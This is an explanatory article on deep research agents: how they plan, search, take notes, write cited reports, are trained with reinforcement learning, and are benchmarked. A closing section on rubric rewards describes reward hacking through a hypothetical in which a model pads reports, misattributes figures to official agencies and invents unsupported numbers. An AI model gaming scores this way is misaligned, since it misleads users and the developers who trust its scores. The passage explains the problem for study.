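# Deep research agents: how they work and how they are measured against human experts

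## What a deep research agent is

A deep research agent is a system built on a large language model that takes an open question, searches and reads many sources over minutes or hours, and returns a long report with citations. People use these agents for desk work that analysts, consultants and research assistants used to do, such as market studies, literature reviews and background research for legal or policy decisions. Their attraction is that they save time. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the aim as cutting jobs like market analysis and legal review from days to minutes.

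The term is about two years old, and Yu found no agreed definition of it. Yu proposed a very wide one, covering any system that uses a language model and tools to help people discover and solve problems, including in laboratory science. Most researchers mean something narrower. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) define a deep research task as one that requires several rounds of web search, some analysis and a high-quality report. Even this definition is loose. When they used a language model to sort 96,147 real queries to a chatbot with web search, 44,019 met the definition, and it is hard to believe that nearly half of these queries called for a research report.

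### The Japan question

DeepResearch Bench is a set of 100 test tasks that doctoral-level specialists and experienced practitioners proposed across 22 fields. One task is to write a market-size report on how many elderly people Japan will have from 2020 to 2050 and what they could spend on clothing, food, housing and transport. The report should take account of population projections, older people's willingness to spend and likely changes in their habits.

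No single page answers this question, but a searcher can find parts of the answer. *Aging Consumers Reshaping Japanese Market*, an article on Nippon.com, reports that food is older people's largest expense, and that housing takes a smaller share of their budgets than of young people's because more of them own their homes. These findings help break down a household budget, but they don't help with estimates for 2050. The population figures are on other sites.

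*Don't Stop Early* (2026), a paper on research agents for companies, contains an outline that one such system drew up for the question. The outline has 3 main questions, 16 sub-questions and, below those, 49 finer ones, such as how demand for housing will divide among owned homes, rented flats and nursing care. One research step, collecting the official population projections, requires eleven figures: head-counts for four years, the share of the total population in each, and growth rates for the three decades between. The system must draw these from two Japanese statistical bodies and one at the United Nations, and note any disagreement among them.

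The question also needs a forecast of what elderly people in Japan will spend in 2050. The writer has to start from a baseline and make assumptions about pensions, prices and habits. Reasonable people will assume different things, so several quite different reports could be good. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two reports on the same task. One estimates total demand under three scenarios and finds that it could hold steady to 2050 if spending per person rises, though the result is sensitive to assumptions about income. The other divides the elderly into several markets, such as people living alone, who may need home care and deliveries, and active retirees, who may prefer travel. Both could meet the requirements, but an investor might want the scenarios while a retailer might want the customer groups.

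### From language model to agent

The engine of such a system is a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its basic training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, so that the token that really came next in a huge body of text gets as high a probability as possible. Take a text of $n$ tokens, and write $w_i$ for the token in place $i$ and $w_{<i}$ for everything before it. Training then makes this sum as small as possible:

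$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \log \frac{1}{p_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i})}.$$

The model writes by picking a next token, adding it to the text and running again, without looking anything up. If it is asked the Japan question and has no tools, it can only produce what its parameters make probable, which may be the right headcount, an outdated one or an invented one.

Tool calls get around this limitation. The model writes text in an agreed format, such as the name of a search tool followed by a query. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model processes next. An agent needs very few tools. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole activity with three: a search that returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and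 snippets, a fetch that returns the content of one page, and a command to stop.

This becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. The model writes a thought about what is missing, then an action. The harness carries out the action and appends the result, called the observation, and the model runs again until it meets a stopping condition. On the Japan question, an agent might search for official projections of the population over 65, fetch the table, find no spending data in it, and then search for household budgets by age. The agent chooses these steps during the run instead of following a sequence written in advance by a programmer. The complete record of a run, with every thought, search, page and draft in order, is called its trajectory.

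At each step, the model can only use what fits in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Research fills that window quickly, and problems can start well before it is full. Yu and colleagues describe "goal drifting", in which details from the pages an agent has read crowd out the original instruction as they accumulate, and the output departs from the user's constraints. For example, an agent that has just read twenty pages on nursing homes may write mostly about elderly care and include only a paragraph on transport, even if the user asked for more.

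The harness controls much of this, including which old observations to drop from the context window. Anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

Many developers also use reinforcement learning to train the model itself for long searches. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers don't have to write out the correct sequence of searches, but they do need a way to score the results, which is easy when the task has one right answer and hard when the output is a twenty-page report.

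Scores come from benchmarks as well as from training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Benchmarks usually mark reports against a rubric, a list of separate criteria that the benchmark's makers settle before they see any answers. For the Japan question, one criterion could be that the report gives the number of people aged 65 and over in 2050 and names the source. Human experts can apply the rubric, but more often an LLM judge does. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the report and the criteria and returns a verdict on each criterion.

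### Chatbots with search, RAG and deep search

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is an older and simpler method. Software finds the passages in a document collection that best match the question and gives them to the model to answer from. The basic version retrieves only once, so irrelevant passages lead to a poor answer. "Multi-hop" versions combine several passages, typically three to five in the standard test sets.

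A chatbot with search runs one or a few queries when a message seems to need them, and replies in a few paragraphs. That is enough to find out how many people in Japan are over 65 this year.

In spring 2025, a deep research agent scored well above a chatbot with search. Du and colleagues scored reports on a scale where 50 means level with a reference report. Google's Deep Research product, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 48.9, and the same model with ordinary search got 35.1. The reference reports came from that same product, which may have raised its score. The gap has nearly disappeared on a newer test, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much of a fixed body of relevant knowledge each report covered. Perplexity's deep research product reached 46.1% and its reasoning model with search 44.8%, while Alibaba's Qwen Deep Research reached 35.2% and its Qwen3.8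 Max with search 36.5%. Claude Opus 5 with built-in search scored highest at 57.0%, ahead of OpenAI's older o3 Deep Research at 49.5%.

The two tests measure different things, so these figures don't establish a trend by themselves. But given these figures, a product's label is a poor guide to whether it does deep research. A model that searches dozens of times and then writes ten cited pages is doing deep research, whatever its maker calls it. The harness may also matter more than the label. Qwen3.8 Max rose to 47.9% when Huang and colleagues ran it in their own research harness, though some of the gain probably came from that harness searching Wikipedia, the source of the scoring criteria.

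Deep search is most similar to deep research and uses the same loop and tools, but its output is different. A deep search agent looks for one hard-to-find fact, such as the flight on which an airliner made an unusually high number of attempts to land, or a complete list, such as every animated film that meets four conditions. The work can be long, but someone can check the answer against a key. A deep research agent has to reconcile sources that disagree, decide what matters and arrange the findings into a coherent report.

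### A formal definition

The most careful attempt to draw these lines is by Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, who worked at Microsoft. They start from a collection of documents, which may be the entire web, and an ideal human expert who does not already know the answer. A query counts as deep research if answering it from that collection has two properties:

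- High search intensity. The expert must process a large number of information units, where a unit is roughly a paragraph. The typical threshold is 20 units, through at least 10 search queries.
- High reasoning intensity. Finding the units, processing them or combining them takes non-trivial reasoning. As a rough test, the problem should take the expert more than ten minutes with tools such as web search.

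A request for the list of papers a conference accepted does not meet the reasoning requirement, and a question about the material used in one paper does not meet the search requirement. "All Oscar-winning films adapted from books by women, with a running time of 80 to 95 minutes" meets both, since the expert has to go through many films and check each one. The Japan question also qualifies easily, because one query for each of the 16 sub-questions in the outline already puts the agent over the threshold.

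Because the definition is relative to a collection, a query can stop being deep research when the collection changes. If someone publishes a page that lists exactly those films, a single retrieval answers the query. Anyone who builds a benchmark on the live web has to account for this, since tasks can get easier even if their wording stays the same.

Java and colleagues represent a task as a triple $(q, A, C)$ of query, answer list and corpus. The list $A$ consists of independent claims, each of which may have supporting sub-claims. If the query is to find a material with certain measured properties, the claim is the material's name and a sub-claim is the paper that reports the measurements.

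The definition covers establishing a report's claims but not writing them up. Java and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, say they do not focus on the writing. They argue that breadth of exploration, rather than length of output, makes a problem deep research. They also set aside computer use, writing code and tools other than search, but grant that complex tasks may need them. A forecast to 2050 plausibly needs such tools, if only to run the scenarios. The definition's thresholds are rules of thumb, as they concede for the reasoning threshold, and ten minutes is short compared with the days a market study can take.

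More importantly for anyone using it, the definition doesn't separate deep research from deep search, and most of the 100 test queries that accompany it can be answered with a material, a dataset, a flight or a list. It also relies on someone being able to write down the correct claims beforehand. That is laborious but possible for the films. For Japan, it is possible for the head-count in 2020 but not for the size of the food market in 2050, which depends on the writer's assumptions. The definition is a good test of whether a question is demanding enough, but it is much less help in judging a report on that question.

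### Precursors

Most of the components of a deep research agent existed before the term did. WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, was a version of the language model GPT-3 that used a text-only browser to search, follow links and collect quotations, then wrote a short answer with references. Its developers trained it on recordings of people doing the same job and on people's choices between pairs of answers. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues showed with ReAct that a model could do a good deal without special training if it was prompted to alternate written reasoning with actions. This is the simplest form of the agent loop, and researchers still compare new designs against it. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, uses ReAct as the baseline that acts without checking its own work.

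Systems that wrote long texts came later. STORM, a Stanford system from early 2024, wrote Wikipedia-style articles. It used a language model to simulate conversations in which writers with different perspectives questioned an expert, whose answers were based on web sources. It then used these conversations to write an outline and, from that, the article. PaperQA2, released in September 2024 by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, searched scientific papers, traced their citations and wrote cited summaries. Its developers compared it with biology researchers on questions about the literature. At the end of that year, Google launched the first major commercial product called Deep Research.

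### Why the reports are hard to measure

Answers to open research questions are hard to check because there is no standard answer to match them against. Du and colleagues call establishing one for complex research queries "almost impossible". By contrast, a programmer can run tests on code, and software can match an answer about a company's revenue last quarter character by character. What counts as comprehensive or well-sourced also depends on the purpose, as Anthropic observes, so a market scan and a scientific report need different standards. Facts also change. New population projections for Japan, for example, would make a report that was accurate last year wrong this year.

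Experts can judge agents' reports, but they don't always agree on which is better. Du and colleagues had three specialists score the reports of four agents on each of 50 tasks. The specialists agreed on which of two reports was better in 68% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Experts are also slow. One may need days to write a report of this kind and nearly as long to check somebody else's, because the checker has to open and read each cited page. Huang and colleagues tested 16 agents on 144 tasks with a total of 44,102 criteria, about 306 per report, which makes some 700,000 verdicts. At one minute each, a single person working full time would need almost six years. Those criteria cover only whether a report contains certain known facts, not whether its other claims are true or whether a forecast like the one for Japan rests on sensible assumptions.

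## How an agent plans, searches, reads and writes

A run of a deep research agent has a research phase, in which it searches and takes notes, and a writing phase, in which it turns the notes into a report. In pseudocode, with illustrative limits of 60 tool calls and three pages per search:

```
brief   = clarify(question)
outline = plan(brief)
notes   = []
calls   = 0

while calls < 60:
    gap = most_important_gap(outline, notes)
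    if gap is None: break
    results = search(write_query(gap))
    pages   = choose(results, at_most=3)
    for page in pages:
        notes += extract(fetch(page), gap, source=page)
    calls  += 1 + len(pages)
    outline = update(outline, notes)

draft  = [write(section, notes) for section in outline]
draft  = attach_citations(draft, notes)
report = revise(draft, brief)
```

In the simplest agents, the model chooses every step and the harness only enforces the limit. Other harnesses fix the order of the stages in code and let the model choose what to do within each one. Fixed stages are easier to inspect and debug, while a model that chooses every step can skip work that an easy question doesn't need.

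### Clarifying and planning

The Japan question leaves a lot open, such as the age at which people count as elderly and whether nursing-home fees are housing costs. An agent can ask the user, or it can choose an interpretation and state it in the report. A one-minute answer could prevent a half-hour run on the wrong topic, but the user may have left, and most people would find five such questions tiresome. A compromise is to let the user intervene during the run. OpenAI's *deep research のご紹介* (2025), the Japanese version of its launch announcement, includes a note from February 2026 that users can now follow a run in real time and interrupt it with new instructions or sources.

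Next the model divides the question into parts, such as head-counts, spending per household and changing habits. A fixed plan is easy to check and to split among several workers, but the model has to write it before it knows much. *WebWeaver* (Li et al., 2025), which describes a system from Alibaba, argues that an outline written before any search reflects the model's outdated knowledge, and one written after a single round of searching is limited to what that round found. The system's planner therefore alternates between searching and rewriting its outline. On the Japan question, it might start with the four spending categories and add a section on people living alone once it finds that they spend differently.

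To test this, Li and colleagues took tasks on which the planner had gone through three rounds of outlining and compared the reports from each round. On DeepResearch Bench, comprehensiveness rose from 48.85 in the first round to 50.82 in the third, and insight rose from 46.33 to 48.35. These gains are modest and may overstate the usual benefit, because the average run had only about two rounds and the tasks that went to three may have been the ones that most needed it.

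### Searching, choosing pages and reading

For each gap, the model writes a query. "Elderly spending Japan" mostly brings up news articles, while a query with the name of the official household survey and an age group is more likely to find the table itself. Queries in Japanese may also find statistics that haven't been published in English.

Answering from the snippets in search results takes little work, but Yu and colleagues list it among the typical errors of search agents, because the needed detail is often only on the page. Search rank is also a poor guide to quality. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that its early research agents preferred pages written to rank highly over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. A stricter option is to limit searches to trusted sites, which OpenAI's product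 has allowed since February 2026. That would work for the population figures, but it could exclude the trade surveys that show what older people want to buy.

Harnesses also differ in how they present a page. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the main options. Cleaned text is compact and works well for gathering facts, but cleaning often removes buttons and menus, so an agent can't open a population table behind a drop-down list of years. A full browser view keeps the controls but is long and noisy. When Kim and colleagues gave an agent both, its model costs on a table-filling task were almost four times the average for agents that only searched, partly because it kept looking at the same page in both forms.

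One research team built an interface that converts each page into labelled text, tables, links and controls, which the agent can search and open selectively. On two deep research tests, the agent needed 17.6 turns per task with this interface, against 28 to 52 with three alternatives. The interface scored less than a point higher than the alternatives on DeepResearch Bench, so its benefit for ordinary reports is mostly that the agent does less work. Its lead was larger on a test that requires calculations from figures in several sources, where it scored 31.1 against 28.4 for the next best interface.

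### Taking notes and finding gaps

A useful note contains the claim, its source and any details needed to interpret it, such as the year, age group and household type for a spending figure. For each page, WebWeaver puts a short summary in the planner's context to guide the next search and stores the detailed evidence, such as quotations and figures, outside the context under an identification number.

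The agent then compares its notes with the outline to find gaps. A missing figure, such as a head-count for 2040, is easy to spot, especially if the plan lists every figure it needs. Gaps in the argument are harder to see. For example, an agent may have excellent data on today's 70-year-olds but no evidence on whether people who are now 45 will spend the same way at 70.

Stopping is difficult for the same reason. A fixed number of rounds makes the amount of work predictable but wastes effort on easy questions. Letting the model decide is more flexible, but models are bad at judging when to stop. *AgentCPM-Report* (AgentCPM team, 2026) collected runs from large models to train a smaller one, and found that the large models often expanded a report indefinitely or stopped at an arbitrary point. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the two methods. At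 the end of each session, the agent checks its notes against a fixed checklist and reopens any item that fails. It stops when nothing fails or when it has used up its sessions.

### Outlining, drafting and citing

WebWeaver finishes its outline before it starts writing. Under each heading, the outline lists the ID numbers of the evidence for that section. A second agent then writes one section at a time, retrieving only the evidence listed for that section and removing that evidence from its context afterwards. Writing this way mattered more than revising the outline did. When Li and colleagues gave the writer the whole evidence store instead, insight fell from 50.02 to 42.72, readability from 49.79 to 43.82, and citation accuracy from 93.37% to 86.73%.

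AgentCPM-Report alternates between drafting and searching. It starts with only top-level headings and writes a complete draft. It then uses the draft to pick the section that most needs depth, splits that section into subsections, and searches and writes again. AgentCPM-Report argues that some gaps appear only when the writer tries to make an argument. For example, a draft on housing in Japan might assume that homeowners will keep living at home, and only then would the writer notice that the notes contain nothing on moves into care.

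The AgentCPM team compared drafting in turns with outlining first, using the same large model for both. Drafting in turns scored 50.72 overall on DeepResearch Bench and outlining first scored 49.90, with the largest gain, 1.19 points, in insight. The overall difference of 0.82 points is too small to show which method is better. An agent's developer would probably gain more from controlling which evidence the writer is given than from choosing between the two methods.

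An agent can add citations as it writes, using the numbers in its notes, or in a separate pass at the end. A separate pass lets it concentrate on the argument while writing, but it must then match sources to claims it has already made, and may settle for ones that are only loosely related. Numbered notes avoid this problem if the model is good enough to use them. With a small model, WebWeaver's citation accuracy was 25%, but further training on recorded runs raised it to 85.9%.

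In the last step, the agent revises the draft. It can rewrite the whole report, which lets it reorganise but may lose good passages, or it can change only the parts that need it.

### Working past the context window

Every step adds text to the context, and the model processes all of it again at the next step. If the instructions take $p$ tokens and each step adds $a$ more, a run of $n$ steps requires the model to process this many tokens:

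$$np + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

If $p$ and $a$ are both 5,000, for example, an agent reads 1.05 million tokens over twenty steps and 4.1 million over forty, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens it reads. By the fortieth step the context has reached 200,000 tokens, the length at which the models in Anthropic's 2025 research system began to cut off older text.

Summaries are the simplest remedy. In an average run, WebWeaver saves 112 pages, which yield about 67,000 tokens of evidence, but the summaries in its planner's context total only 15,000 tokens. However, a summary can drop a detail before anyone knows it matters. For example, a summary of a Japanese spending table might leave out the footnote that the figures exclude people who live alone, and the market estimate would then be wrong for a large share of the elderly.

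Saving sources to files keeps the original text available. In FS-Researcher, one agent browses the web and builds a folder of notes, in which each statement points to a saved copy of its source. An index, a to-do list and a log let a later session continue where an earlier one stopped. A second agent, which has no access to the web, writes the report from this folder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, FS-Researcher scored 52.51 on DeepResearch Bench, against 49.71 for Google's own product with the same model. On a sample of 100 short-answer questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 55% right in FS-Researcher and 43.9% in Anthropic's harness. Both comparisons are between whole harnesses, so they don't isolate the effect of the files.

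As an agent's files accumulate, it needs a good way to locate the right ones. When Kim and colleagues added up to 400 irrelevant pages to an agent's store, the cost of running one file-based agent more than doubled because it often listed the entire folder before deciding what to read.

A more drastic method is to clear the context and start again. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) argues that adding steps to a single trajectory often accumulates early errors and doubtful conclusions. Its agent discards the old context to try a new search path, and it runs a separate check on each candidate answer. This suits deep search, where an answer is short enough to check, but is less obviously suited to a market report, where discarding the context could lose hours of good notes unless they are also saved in files.

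### One agent or several

An agent can also divide the work among several contexts. In the example above, four agents that take five steps each would process 300,000 tokens in total, compared with 1.05 million for one agent that takes all twenty steps.

The best-known description of this design is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025. A lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan to memory so that it isn't lost if the context overflows. It then starts three to five sub-agents, which search in parallel and return their findings, and decides whether more research is needed. Finally, a citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find where each citation belongs.

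The instructions to each sub-agent need to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task, according to the parts of the post that Willison quotes. Without such limits, two sub-agents on the Japan question might both research nursing care and leave out transport. Anthropic's early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query.

On Anthropic's internal test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, which is easy to divide by company. The Japan question is harder to divide because the sub-agent that counts people and the one that estimates spending must use the same age groups. Anthropic warns that tasks with many dependencies between sub-agents are a poor fit for multi-agent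 systems.

Anthropic's single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so the multi-agent system probably used almost four times as many tokens as the single agent it beat. Anthropic says that these systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens". The 90.2% gain is therefore good evidence that a team of agents can make use of a large number of tokens, but it doesn't show that a team would beat a single agent given the same number.

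### A worked architecture: LongCat-DeepResearch

A fairer comparison comes from the Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. Meituan is a Chinese delivery company that develops its own language models, called LongCat. Its research system has three stages:

- **Planning.** Three planners search briefly and independently, and each proposes a plan. A "judge" agent merges the plans, a "critic" searches for missing questions, and a "reviser" fills the gaps. The result, called the ResearchSpec, gives every section a scope, research questions, names or cases it must cover, and some sources to start from.
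- **Research.** Each section goes to its own researcher, which receives the full ResearchSpec and one assignment. The researchers work in parallel, and each writes a complete, cited section from the evidence in its own context. They don't pass summaries to a separate writer, so less detail gets lost on the way.
- **Editing.** Software joins the sections together. A global editor reads the whole draft, finds repetition and conflicts, and decides which section should treat each topic in full. Local editors then change only their own sections.

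The ResearchSpec stays fixed once research begins. A researcher can dig deeper into its own section but can't change the plan, a rigidity that WebWeaver and AgentCPM-Report try to avoid. But the fixed plan allows work on the sections to run in parallel without interference.

The LongCat team traced one run, on a request to review methods of managing investment portfolios. The plan had 19 subsections. The critic flagged that it left out the paper "Deep Portfolio Theory", the reviser added a research question about it, and the topic appeared in the final report. Later, two sections covered the same finding by the economists Fama and French. The global editor assigned the full treatment to one of them, and the local editor cut the other to a short mention with a cross-reference. The cross-reference pointed to "S1.5", a label that no longer appeared in the finished report's headings. Small errors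 like this are typical when a text is assembled from separately written parts.

The LongCat team also removed or simplified parts of the system and scored the resulting reports on subsets of two benchmarks, both of which use rubrics:

| Configuration | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 48.68 | 79.14 |
| One planner, then a reviser | 44.65 | 74.46 |
| One researcher for the whole report | 45.64 | 78.49 |
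| No editing | 48.60 | 78.00 |

Planning mattered most. The system lost more than four points on each benchmark when it used a single planner with no judge or critic. The single researcher received the same ResearchSpec as the team and their combined tool allowance, so this comparison tests the effect of dividing the work better than Anthropic's does. The team scored only 3.0 points higher on one benchmark and 0.7 on the other. The two sides used somewhat different amounts of computation, and the tests differ from Anthropic's, but the result suggests that much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain came from the larger budget.

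Refining the plan further had mixed effects. In a separate experiment, merging three plans raised the final score on ResearchRubrics from 81.67 to 85.13. One round of criticism and revision then raised the plan's coverage of the criteria from 60.5% to 63.1%, but the report's score fell to 84.34, and a second round raised it only to 84.89. A critic can also improve a plan without fixing its main gap. For a request to review the literature on generative AI and jobs, the critic added a missing study of programmers, but the final 121,366-character report omitted other required studies and scored 11.43 out of 100.

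The evidence for editing is weaker still. The standard editor barely changed the scores. An enhanced editor also received source excerpts and instructions to check facts. Three rounds with it raised the DeepResearch Bench II score by 2.5 points over the unedited draft, but the ResearchRubrics score by only 0.1. An LLM judge preferred the edited reports for readability on ResearchRubrics but found them slightly less readable on DeepResearch Bench II, where their score had improved. Some of the score changes were also spurious. In one report, most of the facts that the judge credited only after editing were already in the draft.

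The whole harness made a much larger difference. An older LongCat model averaged 47.0 over three benchmarks when it used a plain ReAct loop and wrote its report directly, and 58.1 in the new harness. The current model averaged 62.1 in the new harness. The two setups had the same maximum budget but may have used different amounts of it, so some of the older model's eleven-point gain may come from doing more work.

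### What more searching buys

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and a research agent uses most of it to run more searches, read more pages and reason for longer. In a chart in OpenAI's launch announcement, the pass rate on expert-level tasks rose with the maximum number of tool calls. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

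Other tests have found that the gains from additional tool calls shrink quickly. In *DeepStress* (2026), a test of deep search agents, several systems stopped improving after a small number of calls. Models set to reason at length kept improving when allowed more calls, and the ranking by correct answers became reasonably stable only at around 50 calls. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of hard search questions about Korea, doubling the limit from 10 searches to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1.0% and raised another's by 4.0%. Most models also searched more on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

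This last result is compatible with Anthropic's, because hard questions take more searching and are also more likely to end in failure. A long run is therefore more likely to fail, even if stopping it early would make the outcome worse. The quality of each search matters too. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), an agent using keyword search made 15.2 tool calls per question, while another system using a search engine that matches by meaning made 73.8 and was no more accurate.

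All of these tests use short answers. For full reports, the best evidence comes from the AgentCPM team, who forced their agent to deepen its draft between 0 and 15 times. Scores for comprehensiveness and insight rose by nearly six points and levelled off at about nine rounds. Their agent searched a fixed collection of 2.86 million documents, mostly abstracts of scientific papers, so an agent on the open web might keep finding useful material for longer.

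At some point, starting again is a better use of tokens than continuing. Suppose an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task and someone picks the best. An eleventh attempt has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best of them all, so the odds are 10 to 1 that the chosen attempt beats it. Those odds equal a 400-point lead on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Every tenfold increase in the number of attempts adds another 400 points.

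*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this as a baseline for four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents improved over the whole range, but at large budgets, continuing a session helped no more than repeated attempts would have. The study covered agents in general, not research agents specifically. Someone also has to pick the best of the repeated attempts, which is simple for code that has to pass a test but much harder for ten market reports on Japan.

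### What a run costs

OpenAI said a run of its product takes 5 to 30 minutes. An average WebWeaver run made about 20 search queries and produced 26,000 tokens of output in 25 writing steps. LongCat's experiments allowed up to 500 searches, 500 page reads, 600 model calls and about a million tokens of model output per task. Running steps in parallel saves time but not tokens. Anthropic reported that it cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

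The choice of model and harness can apparently change the price of a run by a factor of sixty or more. With Kim and colleagues' own interface and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, runs processed 1.87 million tokens and cost just under 10 cents each. With the older GPT-5, a query in FS-Researcher cost 6.10 dollars for three rounds of research, 8.16 for five and 12.54 for ten, so going from three rounds to ten only doubled the price. Both systems scored around 53 on DeepResearch Bench, although the scores may not be strictly comparable.

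Finding the right budget also costs money, because it requires running a whole set of questions several times. The Pi-Serini paper cites a cost of $1,000 to $2,000 for a single experiment with GPT-5.2 on one deep search benchmark.

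## How the models are trained for long searches

Many language models don't reliably search widely, check dates and keep going until they have enough evidence, even when prompted to. Their basic training is to predict text, and very little text records someone making a hundred searches, abandoning the bad leads and stopping at the right moment. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues measured what further training adds for a small model with 4 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the live web rose from 27.5% with search tools but no further training to 35.4% after reinforcement learning with live searches.

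A larger model can make up for some of this. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model nearly 100 times the size of the small model, averaged about 50 across ten benchmarks, less than a point above the small model's final trained version. A developer who can afford to run a very large model may therefore get good results with prompts, although the makers of such models usually train them to use tools too.

The simplest form of further training is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects successful trajectories from a stronger agent and trains the model to predict them token by token. The model learns the format of a tool call and the general course of a search, but it also picks up incidental habits. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model this way. The model improved on most tests with checkable answers but got worse at writing reports.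 On one test that allows only a search tool, it also tried to call tools it didn't have, because they appeared in the training trajectories. Reinforcement learning then raised the report scores substantially but slightly lowered scores on two tests that need expert reasoning.

### Scoring a whole trajectory

Many research agents learn through a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several separate runs on the same question, and a scoring procedure gives each complete run a reward $r_i$. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the run's advantage:

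$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes 8 runs, the number in QUEST, and 2 of them reach the correct answer. If a correct run earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct run gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong run gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$.

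The update makes the model's choices in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Developers normally apply the update only to text the model wrote, such as its reasoning and queries, and not to the pages it fetched.

Every step in a run gets the same advantage, so credit is assigned crudely. If a run makes ten useless searches before finding the answer, those searches still get +1.73. The step that finds the right Japanese spending table gets −0.58 if the run later misreads the table. Over thousands of runs, these errors partly cancel out because useful steps appear more often in successful runs.

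If all 8 runs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Questions that are far too easy or far too hard therefore waste computation, unless the reward gives partial credit. Xie and colleagues kept 864 tasks for reinforcement learning because an existing agent had failed them in every attempt. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model would probably have learned nothing from many of them, but QUEST's scoring gives a nearly complete answer more reward than a useless one.

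Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If seven reports score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer among eight. When the scores come from an LLM judge, a difference of 0.01 may be noise.

Training on a long trajectory as a single sequence also takes a lot of memory. In QUEST, a second model condenses the history whenever the context reaches 16,000 tokens. It sorts the claims so far into trusted, untrusted and uncertain, and attaches a next step to each uncertain one. Training treats each stretch between condensations as a separate example and assigns it the advantage computed for the whole trajectory. This let Xie and colleagues train on trajectories of more than 200,000 tokens with 16 GPUs. Trajectories had at most 100 turns during training, but the finished agent could continue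 for more than 200.

### Rewards for short answers

The easiest reward to compute comes from checking a short answer against a key. Search-R1, an early research system from 2025, applied reinforcement learning to questions with short answers, using a copy of Wikipedia for its searches. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter agent, learned from synthetic questions with single answers while searching the live web. One such question, from Xie and colleagues, is who was the architect of the long-time home of the man who wrote *The Catcher in the Rye*. The agent has to identify the author, then the house, then the architect, but the scoring procedure only checks the architect's name.

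Such questions teach an agent to persist and to combine clues. They don't teach it to decide what belongs in a report, because no part of the reward depends on that. Xie and colleagues compared Tongyi's agent with QUEST-30B, which they trained from a model of the same size on a mixture of checkable tasks and reports. They also tested DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent that Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained for long reports. Mind2Web 2 is a test in which the agent must back its answers with citations:

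| Agent | BrowseComp | Mind2Web 2 | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4 | 16.7 | 40.5 |
| QUEST-30B | 37.0 | 28.6 | 45.3 |
| DR Tulu | not tested | 1.6 | 45.5 |

Tongyi's agent is better at finding obscure facts and worse at every task that involves citing and writing. DR Tulu writes reports as well as QUEST-30B but almost always fails Mind2Web 2. Agents apparently get good at the kind of task they practise, and this carries over to other kinds less than a developer might hope.

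However, the comparison between Tongyi and QUEST does not isolate the effect of the reward. QUEST was first trained to imitate runs from Tongyi's own agent, and Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 polish the reports in those runs. Some of QUEST's lead in writing may come from copying GPT-5.2's style.

### Rubric scores and how models game them

To reward a report, developers usually have an LLM judge score it against a rubric. The model then learns whatever raises the score, which may not be what the rubric's writer intended. Raising the score in unintended ways is called reward hacking. For example, if a rubric for the Japan question gives credit for discussing regional differences and citing official statistics, a model could learn to put a paragraph on regions into every market report, even where it isn't relevant, and to attach a statistical agency's name to figures from elsewhere. It could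 also invent figures without losing points if no criterion penalises unsupported claims.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, identify two common weaknesses in rubrics that make this more likely. General rubrics apply the same criteria to every question, so they miss differences that matter for a particular one. A language model can write a separate rubric for each question, but the criteria may not match what people value in a report.

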